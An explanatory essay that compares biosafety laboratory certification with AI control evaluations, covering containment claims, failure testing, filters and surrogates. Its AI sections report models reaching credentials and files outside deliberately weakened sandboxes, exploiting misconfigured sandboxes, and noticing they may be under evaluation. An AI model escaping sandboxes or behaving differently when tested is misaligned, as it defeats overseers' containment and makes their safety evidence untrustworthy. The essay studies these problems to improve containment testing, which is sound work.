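# Biosafety certification and AI control evaluations as tests of containment

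## What a containment test has to show

Biosafety certification and AI control evaluations both test whether a barrier will contain something dangerous. In biosafety certification, the operators of a laboratory that works with deadly pathogens check that its fans, filters, alarms and sealed doors work, and that the air still flows the right way when a fan stops or the power drops. They do this before the laboratory opens and at intervals afterwards. Control evaluations are much newer and are used by companies that build AI models. A red team of people or other AI systems plays a model trying to defeat its safeguards, and the evaluators measure how often the safeguards hold.

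Biosafety certification and AI control evaluations both support the claim that a hazard will stay inside its barrier. But a virus cannot look for a worn door seal, whereas an AI system that can plan and act may search for a flaw in its barrier or use one it comes across.

### Biosafety levels and barriers

LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* defines a biosafety level as a set of precautions for isolating dangerous biological material in an enclosed laboratory. The United States has four, BSL-1 to BSL-4; Canada calls its equivalents containment levels. BSL-1 work involves microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and needs only an open bench with a sink. BSL-2 pathogens cause human disease, mostly through cuts, swallowing or splashes to the eyes and mouth. BSL-3 pathogens can cause severe disease when inhaled.

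BSL-4 is for pathogens that spread easily through the air, cause severe or fatal disease and typically have no vaccine or treatment. That description comes from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023), the policy under which the US government holds these laboratories to account. Marburg virus is an example in *BSL 4*, a guidance text on Florida State University's safety pages. (Biologists call a pathogen an "agent". Here the word always means an AI agent.)

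Laboratories contain a pathogen with primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers sit closest to the pathogen and mainly protect the person handling it. The most common is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure in which the worker handles samples. *BMBL 6 Appendix A*, the part of the US biosafety manual about these cabinets, calls them "critical primary barriers" that need certification at routine intervals. At BSL-4, the worker either reaches into a sealed cabinet through built-in gloves or wears a full-body suit with its own air supply. Secondary barriers are the room and its air system, which mainly protect everyone else. Fans keep a BSL-4 suite at lower pressure than the rooms around it, so that any leak draws air inwards. The exhaust air passes through HEPA filters, which must stop at least 99.97% of test particles of the size hardest to catch.

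The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* ranks strict adherence to standard laboratory technique as the most important element of containment, ahead of both kinds of barrier.

### Agents, sandboxes, monitors and scheming

An AI model is a computer program that developers produce largely by training it on data. An AI agent is a model in a setup that lets it take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks of many steps, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. An agent that writes and runs code can delete the wrong folder before anyone has read the code, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions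 can cause such damage only if a person acts on its answer.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. It is often a simulated computer that holds only the files for the task, with network access closed or restricted. Its boundary consists of software and settings, and either can be at fault. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes these two kinds of fault. In evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach off-limits resources outside. It did find sandboxes that staff had misconfigured, and models had made use of the errors, though without compromising any outside system.

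A monitor watches what the agent does and raises an alarm or stops it. It may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places sandboxing among the measures that block an action and most monitoring among those that review it later. A monitor that reads the logs an hour afterwards can limit the damage from an escape but cannot prevent one. A laboratory similarly uses walls to contain pathogens and pressure gauges to detect faults.

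A scheming model is one that hides its aims and works against its overseers when it expects to succeed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) counts scheming as a form of misalignment, defined there as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Because a scheming model behaves well when it expects to be caught, its good behaviour under observation is poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Control evaluations therefore assume that the model is scheming and test the safeguards.

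The two fields already share some vocabulary. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It noted that the upper AI levels covered systems nobody had yet built, whereas the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 2026, keeps the levels only as labels for the safeguards on existing models. For future models, the company has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

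### The containment claim

An argument of that sort needs a conclusion precise enough to be wrong. "The laboratory is secure" and "the model is sandboxed" are not, since neither rules out any particular event. A containment claim does, and it has five blanks:

*[Hazard]* will not cross *[boundary]* under *[conditions]* during *[period]*, except with a probability of at most *[p]*.

In symbols, with H for the hazard, B for the boundary, C for the conditions and T for the period:

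P(H crosses B during T | C) ≤ p

The table shows the form filled in for a BSL-4 suite and for a hypothetical but typical AI agent. The entries for the suite follow the federal policy where it provides them.

| Blank | BSL-4 suite | Sandboxed AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Marburg virus in the air of the suite | One version of a model, with its tools and permissions |
| Boundary | The walls, doors, ducts and filters between the suite and everything outside it | The edge of the sandbox: no use of files, passwords or connections beyond it |
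| Conditions | Normal running; failure of a supply or exhaust fan; transfer to backup power; return to normal power | Ordinary tasks, and also a deliberate attempt by the agent to get out |
| Period | 365 days, or until a major change or a major problem | 30 days, or until someone changes the model, its tools or the sandbox |
| Probability | At most p; the policy sets no figure | At most p; the developer has to argue for a figure |

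Under the Federal Select Agent Program policy, laboratory operators must show that in each of the named failures no surge of pressure inside the suite pushes air out across the boundary. They can do this with pressure records from the building's control system. The test therefore covers air movement on one day, during a handful of failures. The claim about Marburg virus also requires that the virus goes only where air carries it, that the filters catch it, that failures missing from the list are rare or harmless, and that the suite will behave in month eleven as it did on the day of the test. The virus could also escape through drains, in solid waste or with people leaving through the chemical shower, and each of these routes needs a separate claim.

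The AI column is harder to fill. An agent is useless if nothing can leave its sandbox, so a description of the boundary has to cover what may pass as well as what may not. (A BSL-4 suite also has to release air and waste, so it filters the air and sterilises the waste.) The hazard has to be defined precisely too, because a model with a web browser poses a different hazard from the same model without one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluation reports to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, how the testers drew out its abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link behaviour in the test to risk in the world. That information would fill most of the column.

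The last blank, p, is the easiest to fill in wrongly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, and in 3.1% of them Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. It would be wrong to use 3.1% for p, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose and most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. The figure is also a share of scenarios, whereas p refers to a period of use. Anthropic's test was closer to a propensity test, which measures what a model chooses to do when an opening exists. The value of p depends on both that propensity and the strength of a properly built sandbox.

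### Verification, validation and certification

People use "verification" and "validation" loosely, and biosafety and AI control use them somewhat differently. Verification means checking that a facility or system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the facility or system built to meet them, serve the purpose. The Singapore glossary phrases verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

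Laboratories use "validation" in a more concrete sense. Under the federal policy, they biologically validate a decontamination system at least once a year by showing that the process works on living organisms. Annual verification then confirms that the volume, pressure and temperature settings have not drifted from those used in the validation. The logic is still close to that of the AI glossary. Validation shows that the settings serve their purpose, which is killing the pathogen, and verification shows that the machine still runs at those settings. A steriliser can therefore pass verification every year and still fail to kill the pathogen if the original validation was poor.

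The same distinction applies to Anthropic's sandbox findings. A misconfigured sandbox fails verification because it does not match its specification. If a model had broken out of a correctly configured sandbox, the specification itself would have been at fault, and checking the sandbox against it would not have revealed the problem.

Certification is a formal statement by a qualified party that an item or facility passed its verification tests. The certificate is dated and names someone to hold responsible, but it adds no evidence about the barrier. It also usually covers less than the phrase "certified laboratory" suggests. The federal policy refers to certification for biosafety cabinets and HEPA filters, while the BSL-4 facility as a whole gets "verification", which the institution performs and documents itself.

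All of this depends on the written requirements. The BSL-4 policy takes its standards from a US manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The manual's foreword describes it as advisory and states that no single document can identify every combination of risks and mitigations in a laboratory.

### Listed failures and deliberate attacks

When the operators of a BSL-4 suite switch off an exhaust fan and watch the pressure, they are testing against a specified failure mode, which is a way of failing that somebody names in advance and then produces on purpose. This method shows clearly whether containment holds under each named failure, but it leaves untested any failure that nobody thought of.

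An adversarial test starts from the bad outcome instead. The red team gets a goal, such as reaching a file outside the sandbox, and may pursue it by any route within the rules of the exercise. Anthropic, for example, gives pre-release models the task of escaping from its virtualization software, the layer that makes one physical machine behave like several separate ones, so that engineers can find and patch weaknesses. Nobody has to list the weaknesses beforehand, but a pass is harder to interpret. One success by the red team shows that the barrier can fail, but repeated failures may mean that the barrier is strong or that the red team was weak, short of time or unimaginative. Shah and colleagues, writing about human misuse of AI, propose compensating for this by giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, and keeping it separate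 from the people who built them.

The right method for a hazard depends on whether the hazard is passive or adaptive. A pathogen is passive. It evolves, but it does not respond to being tested or search for gaps in containment. Ventilation fans fail for reasons unrelated to what is in the room, so engineers can study and list the likely causes and expect the list to remain useful for years. Shah and colleagues argue that when the danger from AI comes from mistakes and there is no adversary, standard safety engineering, including ordinary testing, can reduce the risk drastically.

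An AI agent may be adaptive in both respects. Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, used an opening in 39% of the weakened-sandbox scenarios. The average over likely failures is therefore the wrong measure for an adaptive hazard. If one route in a thousand is open, a passive hazard will rarely drift through it, but an agent that can try many routes may find it and then use it every time.

Agents can also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The Singapore document recounts that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, tested Claude 4.6, the model often said it might be under evaluation. It did so often enough that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes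 their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore mean that the newer model is less inclined to leave a sandbox, or that it is better at recognising a test of whether it will. It is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

Both biology and computing involve passive and adaptive hazards. Much of the harm from AI agents will come from error, and a list of specified failures is a sensible test for that. In a laboratory, the virus has no intentions, but a member of staff can prop open a door, falsify a log or carry out a vial, and can choose to do it when nobody is looking. The US manual handles such deliberate acts under laboratory biosecurity, which has its own section in ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), separate from the criteria for the four biosafety levels.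 Shah and colleagues take their second line of defence from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", which has legitimate access but may be working against the organisation. On that view, the closest laboratory equivalent of a scheming model is an employee with legitimate access.

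## How BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories are verified

In the United States, the legal basis for testing high-containment laboratories is one sentence of federal regulation. *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires that biosafety and containment procedures "must be sufficient to contain" the pathogen or toxin. The rule applies only to institutions that hold pathogens or toxins on a federal list of dangerous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that, outside that list, no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety carries enforceable penalties.

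The regulation does not define "sufficient", but the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the regulation, explains the term in two policy statements. The program's *Policy Statement* (2014) covers BSL-3. BSL-4 had no equivalent until 2023, when the program saw a need for one, according to its presentation *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023). CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed writing the BSL-3 policy into the regulation, partly to make enforcement more predictable. In August 2026, the biosafety rule still had no clause on verifying facilities.

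The BSL-3 policy requires the institution to test the ventilation system under failure before the laboratory opens, and again only after a major change or problem. It also lists 11 checks to carry out every year. At BSL-4, the failure tests are annual too.

### What the program approves and what technicians certify

Besides inspecting laboratories, the Federal Select Agent Program issues each institution a certificate of registration. The certificate is a permission, which CDC describes as approval for named people to carry out specified activities with specified pathogens in specified buildings and rooms. The program counted 230 registered institutions in 2024. Of these, 77% had BSL-3 laboratories and 3%, or about seven, had BSL-4 laboratories.

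Certification in the strict sense applies to individual cabinets and filters, which technicians test against published standards. The label on a cabinet shows the technician's signature, the certifying company's name, and the dates of the test and the next one.

Australia certifies whole facilities. Its Gene Technology Regulator assigns them to four physical containment levels, PC1 to PC4, and *Containment facility requirements*, from the regulator's office (OGTR), describes certification as covering both the building and the competence of its staff. According to OGTR's *Guidance for certification of a PC3 facility* (2022), an applicant for PC3 must meet one set of requirements to be certified and further conditions to stay certified. The scheme applies only to genetically modified organisms, so a laboratory holding just unmodified Marburg virus would not need this certificate. Canada mostly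 uses licences and keeps the term "facility certification" for work with animal diseases foreign to the country. Singapore comes closest to what "certified laboratory" suggests. According to its Ministry of Health's *Certified Facility*, an independent, government-approved body must certify a BSL-3 or BSL-4 facility before it may hold the pathogens on the country's most restricted lists.

### Inward airflow and how it fails

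A BSL-3 laboratory stays at a lower pressure than its surroundings because its exhaust fans remove more air than its supply fans deliver. Air drawn in through gaps around the doors makes up the difference, so an airborne droplet drifts towards the exhaust and away from the corridor. Bauers and Donovan's *Biosafety Laboratory Pressure Control During Failure Modes* quotes a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) design manual that calls for a pressure 12.5 to 25 pascals (Pa) below the surroundings. Even 25 Pa is only about one four-thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

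A laboratory can easily hold that difference while everything runs steadily. Tiffini Lovelace, an architect who helps to test such laboratories, explains in Tradeline's *Getting BSL-3 Labs to Pass Failure Scenario Requirements* (2014) that trouble starts when fans stop and restart in sequence, because each component takes time to react. The federal tests therefore concentrate on those moments. Testers stop a fan, cut the power and then restore it. The required response depends on the laboratory's level and on whether it has backup equipment.

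| Failure produced on purpose | BSL-3 with backup equipment | BSL-3 without it | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust fan stops | A spare fan takes over and no air flows from the laboratory to clean areas | Inward flow may fall to still air, but no air flows out | A spare fan takes over and no air escapes the boundary; supply fans get the same test |
| Normal power fails | The system switches to emergency power without a reversal | Inward flow may fall to still air, but no air flows out | Backup power starts automatically and no air escapes the boundary |
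| Normal power returns | The system switches back without a reversal | The fans restart without a reversal | The system switches back with no surge of pressure towards the areas outside |

A BSL-3 laboratory with no backup can pass its airflow test with still air. The Federal Select Agent Program's BSL-4 policy does not offer this option, because its tests assume a spare fan and an automatic backup supply.

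The pass criterion at BSL-3 is that laboratory air does not leave the containment barrier. The program based this on stricter wording in the US biosafety manual, that under failure conditions "the airflow will not be reversed". Under the policy, air may flow backwards out of the laboratory as long as it stays inside the barrier, which includes the anteroom (the small entry room between laboratory and corridor).

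### A fan failure followed through

A hypothetical BSL-3 laboratory has an anteroom and a spare exhaust fan. The laboratory is normally at −25 Pa relative to the corridor, and the anteroom is at −12.5 Pa. A tester switches off the running exhaust fan.

The supply fan is still blowing, and Lovelace says it typically takes a few seconds to shut down, during which the room "burps" positive. In this example, the laboratory's pressure rises past −12.5 Pa after two seconds, and from then on air can flow into the anteroom. The pressure passes zero after three seconds and peaks at +3 Pa. The spare exhaust fan picks up speed, and the pressure is below zero again after seven seconds and back at −25 Pa by thirty seconds.

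Under the Federal Select Agent Program's policy, a positive pressure reading during a failure test does not necessarily mean that airflow has reversed, so the laboratory does not automatically fail. If the reading was brief and weak, testers may repeat the simulated failure and observe the air directly by holding a smoke stick, or a container of dry ice in water, at the base of the closed laboratory door. The laboratory passes if the smoke hangs still or drifts inwards. It can also pass if the smoke blows into the anteroom, but it fails if laboratory air reaches the corridor. It also fails if the spare fan never starts and the supply fan keeps pushing air out.

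A gauge can mislead because it compares the pressure at two points, which may not be on either side of the door. But if the pressure at the door is higher inside, air will flow out. The standard formula for flow through an opening gives about 6 litres a second for a difference of 3 Pa and a 5-millimetre gap under a door 90 centimetres wide. At that rate, about 24 litres would escape in four seconds. The policy does not define "brief" or "weak", so the result depends heavily on what the tester sees at the foot of the door. The repeat test also may not reproduce the original surge exactly.

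The NIH manual that Bauers and Donovan quote allowed positive pressure for no more than 30 seconds, a limit the four-second surge would have met. The same passage also ruled out any reversal of airflow during a failure, so a laboratory could meet the time limit and still not meet the manual's requirements.

Pressure records can miss the surge. Debra Sharpe, a consultant who spoke alongside Lovelace, often finds that a building's control system logs pressure too infrequently to show that no reversal took place. A system that logged pressure once a minute would have about a one in fifteen chance of recording a four-second pulse.

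Tradeline's report also describes a laboratory in which the exhaust fans slowed down as planned but the supply fans kept running at the same speed because of a faulty pressure sensor. Pressure in the room rose until it lifted the suspended ceiling two and a half inches, damaging the gas pipes that ran through it. Apart from one alarm for the exhaust fan, the control system showed normal conditions, because nobody had set it up to read pressure differences in the right places. The federal list does not mention faulty sensors or badly placed measuring points, but a test that stopped the fans exposed both. Testing a listed failure can therefore reveal unlisted faults, but only if they happen to affect the same equipment.

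The tests can also damage the building. At the University of South Alabama, repeated shutdowns during the programming of a new BSL-3 laboratory's controls brought down the ceiling of one room in August 2013, a month before staff were due to move in. The department head put the direct cost of redesign and construction at almost $1 million. Lovelace advises building ceilings on a rigid frame and letting a BSL-3 laboratory leak in known places, so that air has somewhere to go when the fans change speed.

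### What ANSI Z9.14 adds

The federal policy leaves much of the method open. It calls for "someone with experience and expertise" in the ventilation system to do the initial test, but doesn't specify how to measure a reversal. ANSI Z9.14, a 200-page American standard for ventilation in BSL-3 laboratories, supplies methods. Its current edition, ASSP's *Testing and Performance-Verification Methodologies for Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3)* (2020), covers pressure reversal, failure testing, leakage, interlocks, backup power and the qualifications of the testers. Its stated purpose is to be a single resource for inspecting and testing these systems. Without a common method, two laboratories could both report passing a fan-failure test and mean quite different things by it.

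For poor results, the 2020 edition has new risk matrices that help testers rank deficiencies, and a procedure for correcting deficiencies and retesting until they are resolved to management's satisfaction (NIH, 2020). The institution therefore makes the final judgement. The federal policies do not cite the standard, but institutions can adopt it, and the University of California lists it among the sources for its own BSL-3 requirements.

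### Filters

Airflow tests show where the air goes, and filter tests show what it still carries when it gets there. At BSL-3 the annual check covers HEPA filters in the laboratory's ventilation "if present", since not every BSL-3 laboratory filters its exhaust air. Where filters exist, technicians release an oil mist on the dirty side and compare its concentration on the two sides. (The next section explains why a harmless mist can stand in for a pathogen.)

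The Federal Select Agent Program's training slides, *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023), describe two ways technicians can make this comparison. In a total penetration test, they sample the air downstream of the filter to measure the share of particles that gets through the whole filter, which may be at most 0.03% for a HEPA filter. In a scan test, they look for local leaks in the filter material and around the gasket, and for a filter that does not sit properly in its frame.

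A filter can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the intact part of a filter lets through 0.005% of the particles and a pinhole lets 0.01% of the air through unfiltered. Total penetration is then 0.015%, half the permitted amount. But a probe held directly over the pinhole collects air that has hardly mixed with the clean air around it, so the reading jumps. The pinhole matters even though the total is within the limit, because it may be the start of a tear. The measured total can also be wrong if the air downstream is poorly mixed. If the leak runs along one wall of the duct and the sampling probe is near the other, the measurement will be too low.

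The Government of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Standard* (2022) requires a scan where possible and accepts the single-probe test where a scan is impossible, for instance because the technician cannot reach the face of the filter. The US slides do not rank the two methods. If either test finds a leak, technicians have to patch or replace the filter.

Most manufacturers of the small vent filters on sterilisers and waste tanks advise against testing them with the oil mist, so technicians usually check whether water can pass through them under pressure.

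### Safety cabinets

Technicians certify safety cabinets every year against NSF/ANSI 49, the American standard for cabinet design, performance and field testing. In the most common kind, Class II, the worker reaches in through an open front. Air flows inwards through that opening to protect the worker and downwards over the work surface to protect the sample. The technician tests both flows, uses smoke to check how air moves at the opening, and tests the supply filter, exhaust filter and alarms.

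Some Class II cabinets depend on the building's exhaust to carry their air away. If the exhaust fails while the cabinet's own blower keeps running, contaminated air could come out of the front, towards the worker's face. The technician therefore cuts the exhaust and checks that the blower shuts down within 15 seconds. For Class III cabinets, which are sealed and have built-in gloves, the technician checks the ventilation, low pressure, alarms and filters (one on the supply and two on the exhaust). These cabinets also need a new integrity test if anyone moves them or removes a panel.

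A cabinet's certificate shows only how the cabinet performed when it was tested. The report records the cabinet's model, serial number and location, the instruments used and the result of each test. The Government of Canada's standard warns that people walking past, a door opening or a nearby air vent can easily disturb the curtain of air at the front. A cabinet that passes in a quiet room can therefore protect its user less well when the room is busy. The standard suggests testing for this with smoke while people move about and open doors.

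### The sealed room

A BSL-3 laboratory is designed to allow some leakage, and its ventilation keeps the pressure low so that air leaks inwards. A BSL-4 suite is also kept at low pressure, but its walls are nearly airtight and need a separate pressure decay test. Engineers seal the room, raise or lower its pressure, switch everything off and time how quickly the pressure difference disappears.

*Pressure and Temperature Correction for BSL4‐ Pressure Decay Test* (Memarzadeh, 2009) gives the NIH criterion. Engineers lower the room's pressure to 2 inches of water (about 500 Pa) below its surroundings, and after 20 minutes the difference must still be more than 1 inch. Canada's current standard requires two consecutive tests, each with a loss of at most 50% of the room's maximum operating pressure over 20 minutes. According to the Belgian biosafety site biosafety.be, the standard's 2015 edition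 allowed a loss of at most 250 Pa from 500 Pa, and European legislation sets no numerical limit.

The arithmetic behind the test is simple. Memarzadeh treats the flow through the room's fine cracks as smooth, which makes the leak Q proportional to the pressure difference Δp:

Q = c × Δp

Here c is a constant that depends on the cracks. If the leak slows in step with the pressure, the pressure difference falls by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time:

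Δp(t) = Δp(0) × e^(−kt)

A room that loses exactly half its pressure difference in 20 minutes has k = 0.035 per minute and would lose three quarters of it in 40 minutes. The fraction lost does not depend on the starting pressure, so a percentage can replace a fixed figure, as long as the cracks do not widen under the higher pressure of a 500 Pa test.

A room that passes is very airtight. If a room of 100 cubic metres only just meets the criterion, about 250 litres of air leak into it during the 20 minutes, or 0.25% of its volume. At 25 Pa, a pressure difference more typical of daily operation, it would leak less than a litre a minute. The gap under the BSL-3 door in the earlier example would let through more than a thousand times as much air.

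Temperature changes are the main complication. In a sealed room, a change of 1 °C shifts the pressure by about 350 Pa, more than the entire loss the test permits. During a test at low pressure, cooling of less than a degree could hide a leak large enough to fail the room. Engineers therefore have to record the temperature and correct for it, which is the subject of Memarzadeh's paper.

Pressure decay testing is optional in the United States. The Federal Select Agent Program's BSL-4 policy requires institutions to keep checking the walls, door gaskets and dampers for leaks, and pressure decay testing is one method that "may be used" to do so. A laboratory that relied on visual inspection could comply with federal policy without ever measuring how much its walls leak. Canada requires the test at its highest containment level, and has required it annually since 2022.

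### Alarms, interlocks and breathing air

An interlock is a control that prevents a dangerous combination, such as both doors of an airlock being open at once or a supply fan running with no exhaust. At BSL-4, institutions have to test the interlocks between fans, between airflows and between doors, along with the manual overrides that let staff bypass them. The Canadian standard describes testing doors by opening one, trying to open the other, and then repeating in the opposite order. For access control, testers confirm that a correct code or card opens the door and that an incorrect one leaves it locked. Trying an incorrect code or card slightly resembles what an intruder would do, but it covers only the most obvious attempt.

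Both levels require a check of every alarm, but only BSL-4 requires calibration of the instruments that trigger the alarms. At BSL-4 the institution has to recalibrate its pressure gauges and sensors at least once a year. At BSL-3 the program only recommends calibration, and according to its slides, it is enough for a person to watch the gauge before and after opening the door. This check shows that the gauge responds to a change in pressure, but not that a reading of −12.5 Pa is accurate.

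Workers in a BSL-4 suit laboratory breathe air through a hose, and if that supply fails, they could have to choose between suffocation and exposure. The US policy requires an assessment of air quality for both the main and the backup supply. Canada requires more. Testers must check the switchover to the backup and its alarm, and confirm that pressure and flow hold up with the maximum number of suits in use. They must also inspect each suit's seams and joints and inflate it to look for leaks. Of these requirements, testing at full load comes closest to a worst case, because a backup supply that provides enough air for two people may not provide enough for six.

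### Plans, training, drills and inspections

A laboratory's walls and fans contain a pathogen only if the people inside work properly, so each registered institution must write a biosafety plan. The plan must describe the hazards of each listed pathogen and the safeguards against them, and give a procedure for every validated method of disinfection. It must also explain how staff will avoid contaminating other material they handle in the same rooms. The institution reviews the plan every year.

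Under the training rules in the eCFR, people with approved access must be trained before they enter an area where a listed pathogen is present, or within 12 months of their approval if that comes sooner. Escorted visitors also need training. The training record must state how the institution verified that an employee understood the training. The regulation does not specify a method, so a supervisor could watch the employee take off a contaminated suit or mark a multiple-choice quiz.

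Drills come closest to testing how staff behave. At least once a year, the institution must exercise its biosafety plan and, separately, its incident response plan, which covers events such as fires, power cuts, thefts and releases. It must record how the drill tested the plan, what problems came up, what it did about them and who took part. But the regulation sets no scenario or pass mark, and does not require drills to be unannounced. Staff who know about a drill in advance may follow the procedure more carefully than usual, so a smooth drill is stronger evidence that they can follow it than that they usually do.

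Federal inspectors could see how laboratory staff ordinarily behave, because the law lets them arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. However, the Federal Select Agent Program's checklist for BSL-4 verification mainly covers paperwork. Its 32 items are all tied to the sentence about procedures being "sufficient to contain" the pathogen. Most concern whether the institution performed and documented a particular test. The inspector marks yes, no or not applicable and can add comments. An inspector who doubts an answer can ask for the underlying pressure records or watch someone at work, but the form does not require either.

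## How harmless test materials stand in for the worst pathogen

Technicians test a laboratory's filters with an oil mist instead of a virus, and its sterilisers with spores of a harmless bacterium. Both are surrogate challenges, which are harmless test materials at least as hard to stop or kill as the real hazard. A good surrogate provides a worst-case test without an adversary searching for weaknesses by trial and error, because engineers can work out from physics which particles are most likely to get through a filter, and microbiologists can measure which spores take longest to kill.

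### The particle size hardest to catch

Air filters catch particles much smaller than their openings, and they do so in several ways (Lindsley, 2016, *Filter Pore Size and Aerosol Sample Collection*). They therefore don't work only as sieves, which is how people often picture them.

Particles of about 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) or more have enough momentum to carry straight on when the air bends round a fibre, so they hit the fibre and stick. Particles of about 0.1 micrometres or less are so light that collisions with air molecules push them randomly into fibres. Particles between these sizes are too light to leave the airstream on a bend and too heavy for air molecules to push far. Many still touch a fibre as they pass, but the filter catches a smaller share of them than of larger or smaller particles. The size it catches least often is called the most penetrating particle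 size, and for HEPA filters it is about 0.3 micrometres.

A HEPA filter that stops 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across should stop at least 99.97% at every other size. The US biosafety manual's appendix on cabinets, *Primary Containment for Biohazards*, includes bacterial spores and viruses among the particles that these filters remove more efficiently. For example, a virus 0.1 micrometres across is easier to catch than a 0.3-micrometre oil droplet.

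A harmless mist can test a filter more strictly than the pathogen itself. In *Do We Need to Challenge Respirator Filters With Biological Aerosols?*, Brosseau and Shaffer explain that the test particles do not need to be alive, because capture depends on a particle's size, shape and density, and microbes cannot move through a filter on their own. They also describe ways to make tests of protective mask filters harsher. Testers can use the fastest airflow the filter is likely to meet, and they can neutralise the particles' electric charge, which would otherwise help the fibres attract them. Instruments that detect particles by scattered light are also more sensitive and precise than tests that rely on growing live microbes.

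### Two filters in series

If each of the two exhaust filters on a Class III cabinet lets through 0.03% of the particles that reach it, the share that passes both is

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009

or about one particle in 11 million. Of 11 million particles, about 3,300 get through the first filter and one gets through the second.

Multiplying the two figures assumes that the filters are independent. This assumption can fail if the first filter removes the particles that are easiest to catch and leaves the second with a harder mixture. Gonzales, Elder and colleagues, in *Performance of Multiple HEPA Filters Against Plutonium Aerosols*, found signs of this effect. They tested three filters in series, and each let through less than 0.02% on average, but the share apparently rose from one filter to the next. Testing each filter with particles of its most penetrating size guards against this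 problem, because no mixture of sizes can be harder to catch.

It does not guard against a shared cause of failure, such as a fire that damages both filters. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that a single event had opened both filters completely, the expected share getting through would be about one in 10,000, roughly a thousand times the figure from the multiplication.

The calculation looks cautious when both filters are intact. *Tandem HEPA filter tests*, a study from Los Alamos, found that two filters together cut the concentration of particles by a factor of between 14 million and 3 billion. But the study tested working filters, so it provides no evidence about how often both fail at once.

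### Counting how fast spores die

Some bacteria form spores, which are dormant cells with a tough coat. Laboratories use these spores to test autoclaves, the machines that sterilise waste and equipment with pressurised steam. They usually do this with a biological indicator, often a paper strip carrying a known number of spores. USP, which sets quality standards for medicines in the United States, describes several types of indicator, each containing a known species with a known resistance to sterilisation.

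The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Guidance Document* advises placing indicators in the centre of the load, where steam has the most difficulty reaching. After the cycle, a technician incubates the spore strip so that any surviving spores can grow. The technician also incubates an untreated strip, which must show growth, because a strip whose spores were dead from the start would make any autoclave look effective.

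The D-value is the time that kills 90% of the spores under stated conditions. Each such tenfold fall is a "one-log reduction". If N₀ is the starting number and D is the D-value, the expected number of survivors after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose a strip carries a million spores with a D-value of 1.5 minutes, and the cycle lasts 18 minutes.

| Minutes | Log reduction | Expected survivors |
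|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 18 | 12 | 0.000001 |

The last figure, a millionth of a spore, is a probability. It means that about one strip in a million would still have a live spore. The Federal Select Agent Program describes one in a million as a commonly accepted measure of sterility. In its guidance, the program defines "sterile" as completely free of living microbes, but acknowledges that the results of sterilisation can only be expressed as a probability.

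The spores on the strip must be hard enough to kill. According to Terragene, which makes indicators, the international standard for steam requires at least 100,000 spores and a D-value of at least 1.5 minutes. A US pharmacopoeia standard, *Biological Indicator for Steam Sterilization, Paper Carrier*, also sets a minimum survival time. For the strip in the example, that time is six minutes, after which about 100 of the million spores should still be alive.

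### From the surrogate to the pathogen

A passed test supports a claim about the pathogen only if four premises hold, and each is open to objection. The surrogate must be at least as hard to stop as the pathogen. Its response must follow the same pattern beyond the measured range. The test conditions must match the conditions of use, and testing must not change the pathogen.

A surrogate may be the hardest challenge for one barrier but not for another. Terragene's summary of the standards lists one species of bacterium for testing steam and hydrogen peroxide, and a different one for dry heat and ethylene oxide gas. Lindsley notes that the particle size that penetrates a filter most easily changes with airflow, electric charge and the amount of dust already on the filter. In one set of measurements he cites, filters made of thin plastic film with straight holes performed worst at around 0.05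 micrometres, so a test at 0.3 micrometres would have missed their weakest point.

Extrapolation matters most in sterilisation. If a strip carrying a million spores shows no growth, a tester can be 95% confident only that the expected number of survivors is below three, a reduction of at least 5.5 logs. The other 6.5 logs in the example come from assuming the spores keep dying at the same rate. To confirm a one-in-a-million figure directly, a laboratory would need about three million strips with no growth on any of them.

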